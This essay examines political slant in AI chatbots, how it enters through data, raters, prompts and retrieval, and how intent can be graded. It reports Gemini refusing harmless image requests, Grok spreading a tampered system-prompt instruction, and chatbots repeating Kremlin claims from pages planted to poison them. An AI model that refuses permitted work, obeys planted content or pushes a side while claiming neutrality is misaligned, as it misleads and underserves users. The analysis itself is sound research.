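# Whether intent matters when judging and auditing slant in AI systems

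## What is slant in an AI system, and what makes it intended?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. People now ask chatbots political questions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 13% of eligible UK voters may have consulted one when deciding whom to support. Researchers have repeatedly found that chatbots' answers lean politically, most often to the left, and the companies that build them have begun to publish their own tests. Finding a lean does not establish whether anyone intended it, or whether it matters if they did.

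Slant is a systematic tendency of a system's answers to favour one side of a contested question, in content, emphasis, tone or refusals. Suppose a city is about to vote on a rent-control measure, and someone asks a chatbot about it in 100 separate conversations. The chatbot argues for the measure in 70 answers and against it in 30.

The word "systematic" matters because language models pick their words partly at random, so even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes take a side. One answer in favour of rent control is little evidence of slant. Seventy out of 100 would be much stronger evidence, because a fair coin lands heads 70 or more times in only about one of every 25,000 runs of 100 tosses. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on removing bias from language models, formally defines a model as biased if, on some set of inputs, the distribution of its outputs differs in a structured and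 repeatable way from a reference distribution of "intended, justified, or normatively fair" responses.

That reference distribution is hard to choose. The coin calculation assumes that a fair chatbot would split 50–50. Someone who thinks the answers should track the views of housing economists, or of the city's voters, would start from a different number and might find that 70 shows a larger slant, a smaller one, or one in the opposite direction. The word "intended" is also a problem because, read literally, it would clear a developer who wanted a pro-rent-control chatbot and got one, since the outputs match the intention.

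Slant is different from factual error. If a chatbot describes tenants who kept their homes under a rent law but never mentions landlords who stopped building, its answer is slanted even if everything it says is accurate. Getting the law's date wrong would be an error that helps neither side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias that can occur without a false statement: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's stance, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing political questions without a valid reason. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses four overlapping flags, for ignored trade-offs, loaded framing, omitted arguments, and moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. Factual errors can still create slant if most of them help the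 same side.

A stance that the user asked for is not slant. If a campaigner requests a speech in favour of rent control, a one-sided speech is the right answer, and OpenAI exempts such requests when it scores coverage. But slant can still show up when responses to opposing requests are compared. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that requests the same task from two opposing sides. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other does badly, even though each user got the stance they asked for.

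### Neutrality without a zero point

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no neutral point exists. A moderate view between left and right is itself a political position, and declining to take a side helps whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values, such as tolerance and civility. OpenAI ran into a practical version of this problem. On its bias scale from 0 to 1, even the reference answers it created to illustrate objectivity score above zero.

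Fisher and colleagues propose that AI systems approximate neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They offer eight techniques for doing so. Within a single answer, a system can refuse, give related information without answering directly, set out all the reasonable views, or take a side and label it as a side. Across all its answers, it can treat every user alike ("uniform neutrality"), mirror each user's leanings ("reflective neutrality"), or come with published documentation of its biases. The eighth technique applies to the whole market, where many systems with different leanings might balance one another.

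Each technique has a drawback. Refusals frustrate people and can deny them information they need, while a survey of every view may make weak arguments seem stronger than they are. Some of the techniques also conflict. If 70 of the 100 questions about rent control had come from tenants who favour it and 30 from landlords who oppose it, a 70–30 split would fully satisfy reflective neutrality but violate uniform neutrality.

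Fisher and colleagues begin with a formulation by John Rawls, in which a neutral state does nothing *intended* to favour one comprehensive view of life over another. By that standard, an unintended slant would not breach neutrality. The definition of slant above covers only the answers, so intent is a separate question. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully answer it, because nobody can fully discern what a decision-maker meant. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same work, *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), says only that intent and impact are hard to measure, which seems the better description.

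### Where slant can enter

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and slant can enter at any of them. Training starts with bulk text, mostly from the web. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of three openly documented models and had two other language models sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the bulk documents leaned either way, and among those there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. On eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare, the stances in the data correlated at 0.88 with the stances of the models. In most cases the match was already present in the base model, which has been trained only on the bulk text. A correlation across eight issues cannot prove cause, but it does make the source text a serious candidate whenever a model leans.

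Bulk text can also include material written to serve someone's purpose. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million articles from state media, outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. State media make up 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, so a developer who collects Uyghur text only to teach a model the language also collects a good deal of government messaging.

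Developers also choose what to filter out of the data they have collected. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual model, describes special filtering of Russian-language text to deal with state propaganda. Russian law suppresses one side of some topics, such as LGBT rights, so the state's view of those topics is more common on the Russian web than honest agreement would make it. The filter is deliberate and affects one side more than the other. Whether it adds or removes slant depends, again, on the reference point.

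Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, ratings and written principles. Raters, who may be people or other AI models, compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. If a rater already agrees with the pro-tenant answer and so finds it slightly better argued, he passes that preference on without noticing. Fisher and colleagues think that bias from data and raters is often unintentional and sometimes deliberate. Ceron and colleagues had post-training data for only one of their three models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to one in that model's example answers and by 4.46 to one in its preference data. Both ratios are far higher than in the bulk text, although political material was rarer in the post-training data.

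Written principles show what a developer is aiming for. Anthropic has published some of the traits it rewards in training, including answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal. The same method would work just as well for training a model to favour rent control.

Companies can also steer a finished model through the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic reports that its system prompt can substantially change Claude's responses. Businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy, so the party that intends a slant may be the developer's customer.

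Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. OpenAI left web search out of its bias evaluation because separate systems handle retrieval and the choice of sources, so a model can pass that evaluation and still give slanted answers when it searches the web. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports on questions about topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of its 128 relevant answers. Because the questions deliberately targeted gaps in coverage, the results don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, but they do show how little competition a planted page may face.

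Finally, slant can enter through personalisation. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used labelled material from the US Congress to train simple classifiers on the internal states of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tam found a direction in those states that corresponds to partisan identity and shapes the text the model produces. If a model encodes its user's politics in this way, the user's cues can slant its answers even if nobody at the company chose a side.

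### Grades of mental state

Between a secret order and an honest accident there is a lot of room, and criminal lawyers have mapped it more carefully than most. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for US criminal statutes from 1962, has four grades of fault and also allows for offences that require none. Slant as such is not a crime. The definitions are useful because they are sharp, and they carry over to AI without much strain:

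- Purpose: the result is the person's conscious object. An owner tells staff to reward answers that favour rent control, in order to get more of them.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain. A company retrains its chatbot to sound more decisive, sees in its own tests that the new version will argue for rent control far more often, and releases it anyway.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A manager hears that most of the raters on housing questions come from one tenants' network, sees what that could do to the answers, and skips the check to meet a launch date.
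- Negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk and was not. Nobody at the company wonders about the raters' politics, though a careful developer who had read the published research would have.
- No fault: the company tests its housing answers with care and finds nothing, and a lean appears later from a source that no reasonable test would have caught.

Recklessness and negligence under the Code also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so a small lapse does not qualify.

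In the Code, "intentionally" means purposely. Slant is intended in the same sense if someone with control over the system aimed to produce it. A rough test is to ask how that person would react if the slant disappeared. An owner who had ordered the slant would call its disappearance a failure, while a company that wanted a more decisive chatbot and got slant as a side effect would lose nothing it cared about. Emergent slant results from data, training methods or raters' habits without anyone aiming for it. Tolerated slant also began without a plan, but the developer has since learned of it and left it in place.

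Tolerated slant is closer to possession, as the Code treats it, than to a mere failure to act. The Code generally doesn't punish omissions unless some law imposes a duty to act, but it counts possession as an act once a person has been aware of controlling a thing for long enough to have got rid of it. A developer that has known about a slant for months, and could have retrained the model, is in much the same position.

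Güver (2024), in *The Unity of Motive*, reports a common distinction between intention and motive: intention is the "what" of an action and motive is the "why". In the English case of *Inglis*, a mother injected her son, who was in a coma, with a lethal dose of heroin to end what she saw as his suffering. The court held that she had killed him intentionally and that this was murder; her compassion made no difference to the conviction. Güver thinks criminal law is wrong to disregard motive in this way, but the distinction is useful for AI. An owner might order a slant towards rent control out of conviction, to please advertisers or to comply with a law, and the intent would be the same in each case. Conversely, a company motivated only by profit may end up with a slanted chatbot that it never intended to build.

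### Whose intent?

A company has no mind of its own, so the law must attribute somebody's state of mind to it, and legal systems disagree about whose. *The Senior Management Mens Rea* (Skupski, 2011) contrasts two American rules. Under the federal rule, a corporation is criminally liable for what any agent does within the scope of their authority and for the company's benefit, even if the agent disobeys express instructions. The Model Penal Code generally requires that the board or a senior manager authorised, commanded, performed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Penal liability of corporations and unincorporated associations* contains nearly the same words.

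*12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, a guide for practitioners from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, explains that under the federal code, a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated a breach can also establish the company's fault. The guide maintains that some human agent must still have had the relevant state of mind. It also notes the legal scholar Eric Colvin's contrary view that intention can lie in the culture even where no individual had it.

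An engineer might quietly add a line favoring rent control to the system prompt, believing that users will like it. By analogy with the federal rule, the company intended the slant. Under the Model Penal Code's approach it did not, unless someone senior knew of the risk and tolerated it. Under the Australian approach, much would depend on whether colleagues could reasonably expect management to approve. A rater at an outside contractor who deliberately scores pro-tenant answers higher is a harder case, since raters control a small part of the training and may never meet anyone from the company.

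If a government orders a company to tilt its AI system's answers, the slant is intended, because the people who control the system introduce it to comply with the order. A government that instead fills the web with its own articles has a purpose but doesn't control the system.

### One result, six histories

The chatbot that argued for rent control 70 times out of 100 could have come to do so in at least six ways:

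- (A) The owner secretly ordered staff to make it favour the measure.
- (B) The company published an editorial stance in favour of rent control and built the chatbot to match.
- (C) Raters preferred answers that favoured rent control, and neither they nor anyone else noticed.
- (D) The bulk text contained more argument for rent control than against it, and the model absorbed the balance.
- (E) The lean arose by accident, the company found it in a test, and the company left it in place.
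- (F) Outsiders planted web pages in favour of the measure, and the chatbot retrieved them.

The 100 answers are identical in all six cases. A and B are both intended slant, and the owner's motive could be the same in each, but B's users can find out about the slant. A is hidden slant, meaning slant that users are not told about and cannot readily notice. C and D are usually hidden too, and slant can be hidden without anyone planning to hide it. C and D are emergent, and either could involve negligence or no fault, depending on what a careful developer would have checked.

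E is tolerated slant, and the company's state of mind changed on the day somebody read the test results. F fits the categories least well. Somebody aimed at the slant, so it is not emergent, but they had no control over the system, so it is not intended slant in the sense used here. If the company learns about the planted pages and lets the chatbot keep using them, F also becomes tolerated slant.

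## How have known slants come about?

Nobody outside an AI company gets a history as clear as the six just listed. The public usually has some odd answers from the system, a statement from the company about the cause and, if the developer has released its model or data, whatever researchers can reconstruct. In most of these statements, the company blames either the data or somebody who did something they should not have done. Five cases are documented well enough to check whether those two explanations exclude each other.

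### The left lean of mainstream chatbots

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that leading language models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics". It blamed "the types of training data available on the internet", as 404 Media reported. Gizmodo noted that Meta had not disclosed Llama 4's training data, so outsiders could not check the explanation against it.

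If a chatbot's lean comes from bulk web text, the base model should already have it before post-training turns that model into a chatbot. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) compared base models and chatbots released up to 2024. He compared their wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified their policy recommendations, scored how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures, and gave them three political-orientation quizzes. All 20 chatbots came out left of centre. The base models leaned only mildly left on the first three measures and were near the centre on the quizzes. Every base model had a smaller overall lean than the least slanted chatbot.

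A base model may have absorbed the political lean of its data without showing it in a quiz. Base models often ramble, and Rozado points out that incoherent text makes any measure of political lean noisy and weak. Post-training may therefore only appear to be the main cause.

Ceron and colleagues had better material for this question because the developer of one recent model, OLMo 3, publishes its intermediate versions and the data for each stage. The model's political stances pointed in the same direction at every stage but varied in strength. The example answers used in post-training took significantly stronger stances than the bulk text on five of eight policy issues, and the preference data did so on three. These findings fit Rozado's results if the bulk text sets the direction of a model's stances and post-training strengthens them, but they come from only one model family.

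Other kinds of bias don't all follow that pattern. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) looks at social biases, such as stereotypes, in more than 780 saved versions of models and reports that they appear very early in training on bulk text and then barely change. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) describes a "deep" bias that stays close to its level in the base model and a "shallow" bias that later training stages keep adding. The overall bias rate it measured was 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after a last round of reinforcement learning.

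Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found one way that post-training may strengthen a political lean without anyone intending it. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's candidate answers so that training can push it towards the higher-scoring ones. The reward models they trained on datasets meant to teach truthfulness tended to lean left. Existing reward models built from ordinary human ratings also leaned left, and larger ones leaned further. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether the lean comes from the datasets or from what models learn about truth and politics. Either way, a developer who aims only for accuracy can end up with a model that has a political lean.

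Meta's explanation therefore looks incomplete. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) also quotes experts who trace much of the bias to training data but call the full picture more complex. Part of the complexity is that training data includes both web text, which a company doesn't write, and example answers and ratings, which it chooses or commissions. A slant that came from the data could be accidental, careless or planned.

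None of these studies shows that a major developer wanted a left-leaning chatbot, but they can't rule it out either. Rozado's comparison included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, whose makers had fine-tuned them on politically skewed text. Both showed the slant their makers intended, and Rozado describes this kind of training as relatively cheap.

Meta, by contrast, deliberately tried to make Llama 4 lean left less than its predecessors. GLAAD, an LGBTQ+ rights organisation, told Axios that it had already noticed the new model referring to discredited conversion therapy practices in some answers. If Meta's correction caused this, a deliberate change also introduced an unintended error.

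### Gemini's images of people

Google's trouble with Gemini in February 2024 followed the same course on a larger scale. The company had let its chatbot create pictures of people. Users soon circulated images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complained that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google paused the feature three weeks after its launch. In the company's account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan apologised for images that were "inaccurate or even offensive".

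Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes Raghavan naming two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a wide range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as a picture of a historical army, so the feature produced false images of history. The model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended, so it refused harmless requests.

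Google's admission that it had adjusted who appears in Gemini's pictures is easy to believe, since the company gained little by making it. Raghavan also denied that the refusals were intended, writing, "We did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group." That denial is more convenient for Google, but it is also plausible, because it is hard to see what anybody there would have gained from pictures of Black Nazis.

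The rough test for intent is whether the people in control would miss the slant. Google would have been relieved to lose the historically false pictures, but would have called it a failure if requests for, say, a group of doctors had stopped producing a range of people. The same tuning produced both effects. An outsider who saw only the pictures could reasonably, but wrongly, have guessed that Google wanted both or that both were bugs.

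### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (404 Media, 2025) includes the example of a baseball podcast that had asked Grok about a player's statistics.

xAI's explanation was that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI added that the change had bypassed its review process and that it would stop employees from altering the prompt in that way again. The company did not say what had happened to the people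 involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. It had blamed the same kind of change for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) reported.

Some users put the question to Grok itself. One reply, quoted by SpaceDaily, was that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic. According to eWeek, CNBC got the opposite answer, that nobody had programmed Grok to promote such theories. Both answers are weak evidence, because a language model can repeat an instruction in its prompt but has no record of who wrote it or why.

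Musk, who was born in South Africa, had earlier accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". The altered prompt matched a topic the owner cared about, which justifies asking whether he knew of the change but isn't evidence that he did.

xAI's statement does establish that a person with access to the system gave it a political instruction. Few companies have come so close to admitting an intended slant. Even so, the result went beyond any sensible plan: someone who wants to persuade people about South Africa has no reason to do it under a question about baseball. The instruction was deliberate, and its spread into unrelated conversations was probably a side effect of how the model handled it.

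The July episode had more in common with Gemini. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after xAI added a line to its system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI then removed the line. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he was not surprised (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). He said that models first learn from unfiltered online text and do not "precisely understand their system prompts", and that the changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material.

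If Hall is right, the slant required both the prompt and the data. The web text contained the material, and the new line in the prompt made the model more likely to use it. xAI plainly wanted a less restrained chatbot, but nothing in the company's behaviour suggests that it wanted this result.

### Chinese models

In China, some slant is deliberate because the law requires it. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and early 2025, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan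 refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8%. One Chinese model's answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

Current models still differ in this way, though not uniformly. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models using 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the claim that the military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving the critical ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance rate fell by 55 percentage points, while ten models had drops of less than 10 points.

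However, a refusal or a false answer need not come from an order. Chinese censors have spent decades removing material from the web, so a model may have had little to learn from. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, call the effect of such censored text "censorship bias". Pan and Xu tested how far it could explain their results. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign developers. The developers' models also differed much less on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against a general difference in technology or caution.

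ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one tested that predated the 2023 rules. Its openness might be due to that timing or to its academic origins. Pan and Xu say their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. Still, compliance is the best explanation for a large part of the pattern, because the law requires certain omissions, a regulator checks for them, and the models make them.

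Another way to separate the causes is to compare models before and after they are trained into chatbots. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) did this with seven small open models whose base and chatbot versions are both public. They described conflicts between two countries, for example one shooting down the other's military aircraft after it had entered its airspace, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked the reverse question, to make sure they were measuring a preference for a country. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to even on China, while the chatbot favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

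Qwen was the extreme case, and the only model that ended up clearly pro-China. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction you would expect from where its developer is based. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which moved against China. Six out of seven can easily happen by chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032.

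This result seems to conflict with the OLMo 3 evidence, where the lean was present from the start, but the two studies measured different things. One measured a preference between countries, and the other measured positions on welfare and migration. Bladon and Bent also concede that a base model may have a preference that their multiple-choice questions don't reveal. More important for the question of intent, they can't tell whether a developer intended post-training to make a model favour China or whether the preference was a by-product of training for something else.

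*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a different method but runs into the same obstacle. It compares the internal activity of base and post-trained models to find topics on which they diverge. Politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first for Qwen 2.5 but did not stand out for Meta's Llama 2. The paper calls the sensitivity "deliberately installed" in one passage, but a later passage does not go that far, because comparing the two versions can't separate a planned behaviour from any other effect of post-training. The later passage is right, since tracing a change to post-training narrows down when it happened and who was in charge but doesn't show what they intended.

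Comparing a model's answers across languages can also mislead about the source of a slant. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek's bias on Taiwan's sovereignty was worse in English than in Chinese, the reverse of what we would expect if the bias came from Chinese training text. The paper's explanation, which it presents as speculation, is that the developer may have tuned the English answers for foreign audiences.

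Inherited slant is easiest to see in models that the Chinese government does not regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese portion of a large open training dataset for text that overlaps with articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found more than 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so filtering out official domains would miss most of them.

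Waight and colleagues tested whether state-scripted news can change a model by giving Llama 2 extra training on it. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers could not alter the training of commercial models, so they compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English. Research assistants, who saw the answers unlabelled and in a common language, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On topics unrelated to China, the split was about even.

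GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Messing (2026), one of the paper's authors, has repeated the core tests on current ones. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The Chinese state certainly meant to shape what its citizens read, but Waight and colleagues think its influence on language models has so far been unintentional. A propaganda department can thus slant an American company's chatbot without either of them planning it.

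In China, the distinction between slant that comes from the data and slant that is deliberate becomes less clear, because regulation also covers the training data. The rules require lawful data, and Pan and Xu quote an official report that BaiChuan dropped "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for collecting web text. If a developer removes pages about a protest to satisfy a regulator, the resulting gap in the model's knowledge comes from the data and is also deliberate. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 as a combination of bulk training, post-training under state-mandated constraints and filters outside the model. Developers have since made versions that answer the suppressed questions, because the model's weights are public.

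### Pages planted for chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network seemed to be targeting chatbots rather than human readers. This practice is now called "LLM grooming". The evidence of purpose is circumstantial, but such a purpose could explain why the network publishes so much for so few readers.

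A March 2025 test bears on whether the grooming works. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. Gizmodo reported that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a later study published in 2025 by the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found a much lower figure. It put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times each from each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The study also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure questions that could get past safety filters, and for counting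 some claims as repeated when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation.

The paper's own explanation is the "data void", a topic on which reliable sources have published little. Almost all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were responses to narrow questions about stories that hardly anyone else had covered, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. According to the paper, successful grooming should have produced such citations across all kinds of questions.

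This argument is good evidence against a general takeover of chatbots by Russian text. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because somebody who wanted to influence chatbots with little effort would look for gaps, and according to the study itself, people can create data voids on purpose. The gap explains why the page surfaces but not why it exists, which depends on the publisher's purpose. The Global Disinformation Index found a success rate of roughly seven in ten for two newer models on questions chosen to hit such gaps. That result is consistent with both data gaps and grooming, since no success rate, high or low, shows what the publishers wanted.

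Most of this evidence concerns pages that chatbots find by searching. Planted text can also enter the training data and shift a model's preferences. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed this with web comments and small models, although post-training reduced the effect more in the larger ones. Developers can act against both problems. The makers of *TildeOpen LLM* removed the Pravda network's sites and other domains under EU sanctions from their training text.

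### Grading the five cases

The *Model Penal Code*'s grades apply to a person and a result, so most of these cases need more than one.

| Case | What somebody wanted | What they probably did not want |
|---|---|---|
| Left lean | Helpful, accurate answers | A political lean |
| Gemini | A wide range of people in images | False history and refusals |
| Grok, May | A set response on South Africa | The same response to baseball questions |
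| Grok, July | Fewer taboos | "MechaHitler" |
| Chinese models | Compliance on sensitive topics | Leans inherited from state-shaped text |
| Pravda network | Pro-Russian claims in answers (the publishers) | The same claims (the developers) |

No evidence suggests that developers created the left lean on purpose. Developers of early chatbots may have been blameless, or negligent if they never thought to test for it, but developers can no longer claim they didn't know. A company that measures the lean and releases the model anyway is tolerating the slant, and its grade of intent is knowledge. That grade would apply whether the company works to shrink the lean or ignores it.

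Google intended its images to show a range of people. It was probably negligent about the historically false images, or reckless if testers had seen such images before the launch and managers went ahead anyway. xAI's conduct in July also raises the question of negligence or recklessness, but xAI had loosened the restrictions on a chatbot that had already embarrassed it in May.

Whoever edited the prompt in the May incident intended the slant. Whether xAI also intended it depends on the rule for attributing intent to a company. Under the Model Penal Code's rule, someone senior would have to have backed the edit or recklessly tolerated it. The February incident is relevant to recklessness because it had shown the company that people could change the prompt without approval.

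A Chinese developer that trains its model to avoid Tiananmen acts with purpose, even if its motive is to obey the law and it would drop the restriction once the law allowed. If the model inherits a slant from censored text, the developer's level of fault could range from none to knowledge. The same range applies to an American company whose chatbot is more favorable to Beijing in Chinese. In the case of the Pravda network, outsiders probably acted with purpose. Developers who had never heard of the network were at most negligent, but those who know about it and leave its pages in their search results are at least close to reckless.

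If the two Grok incidents count as one case, deliberate acts and unplanned causes both contributed to the slant in four of the five cases. Only the left lean has no known deliberate source, and companies that know about it must now decide whether to leave it in place.

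## Does slant have the same effects whatever its origin?

Suppose two undecided voters each ask a chatbot about a rent-control measure and read the same three paragraphs in favour of it. One chatbot favours the measure because its owner secretly ordered it to, and the other picked up the slant from web text. Neither voter knows where the slant came from, and it is hard to see how its origin could change either vote. According to the argument from effects, origin makes no difference to the harm because people respond to the words and can't see the history behind them.

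It is close to a truism that a single slanted answer has the same effect on a reader who doesn't know its origin, whether or not the slant was deliberate. An experiment couldn't test this, because both groups would read identical text with identical information about it. But dismissing intent on these grounds requires the broader and doubtful empirical claim that deliberate and accidental slants tend to expose similar people to similar words for similar lengths of time.

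The argument also holds only if readers don't know where an answer came from. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, gave some people a short message implying that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party. A conversation with it then corrected their mistaken beliefs 28% less than it did for people who saw a neutral message. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people that someone can prompt a language model to persuade and that it may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut belief change by about half. So a model with a published editorial stance may well persuade fewer people than one slanted by a secret order, even if their answers are identical. But this difference would come from what readers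 believe, not what the owner wanted, so a warning label on an accidentally slanted model should also make it less persuasive.

### Models told to take a side

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers slanted a model on purpose. In an early one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant changed what they wrote and shifted the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

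In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without mentioning that it might be biased. In one task, people discussed obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover money between four services. Democrats who had talked to the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who had talked to the liberal model moved money the other way.

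About 54% of the people with a slanted model recognised the slant, and it seems to have influenced them as much as everyone else. This seems to conflict with the warning experiments, but those gave warnings at random, whereas chance didn't determine who noticed the slant here. The groups who did and didn't notice were also small. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the chat.

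Two much larger studies appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2025. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and one told to argue with facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

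When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Optimising a model for persuasion therefore changes what it writes, producing more claims and more false ones.

In the *Nature* study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The effects on candidate preference were larger than Lin and colleagues would have expected from video advertisements, and roughly a third of the shift persisted for more than a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the study tested open advocacy rather than hidden slant.

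AI's skill at persuasion is also no longer in doubt. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

### Models nobody told to persuade

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, looked for the same kind of influence without the instruction. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 695 registered voters each had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. All three models favoured Biden. His lead among these voters grew from 0.7 points before the chats to 4.6 points afterwards.

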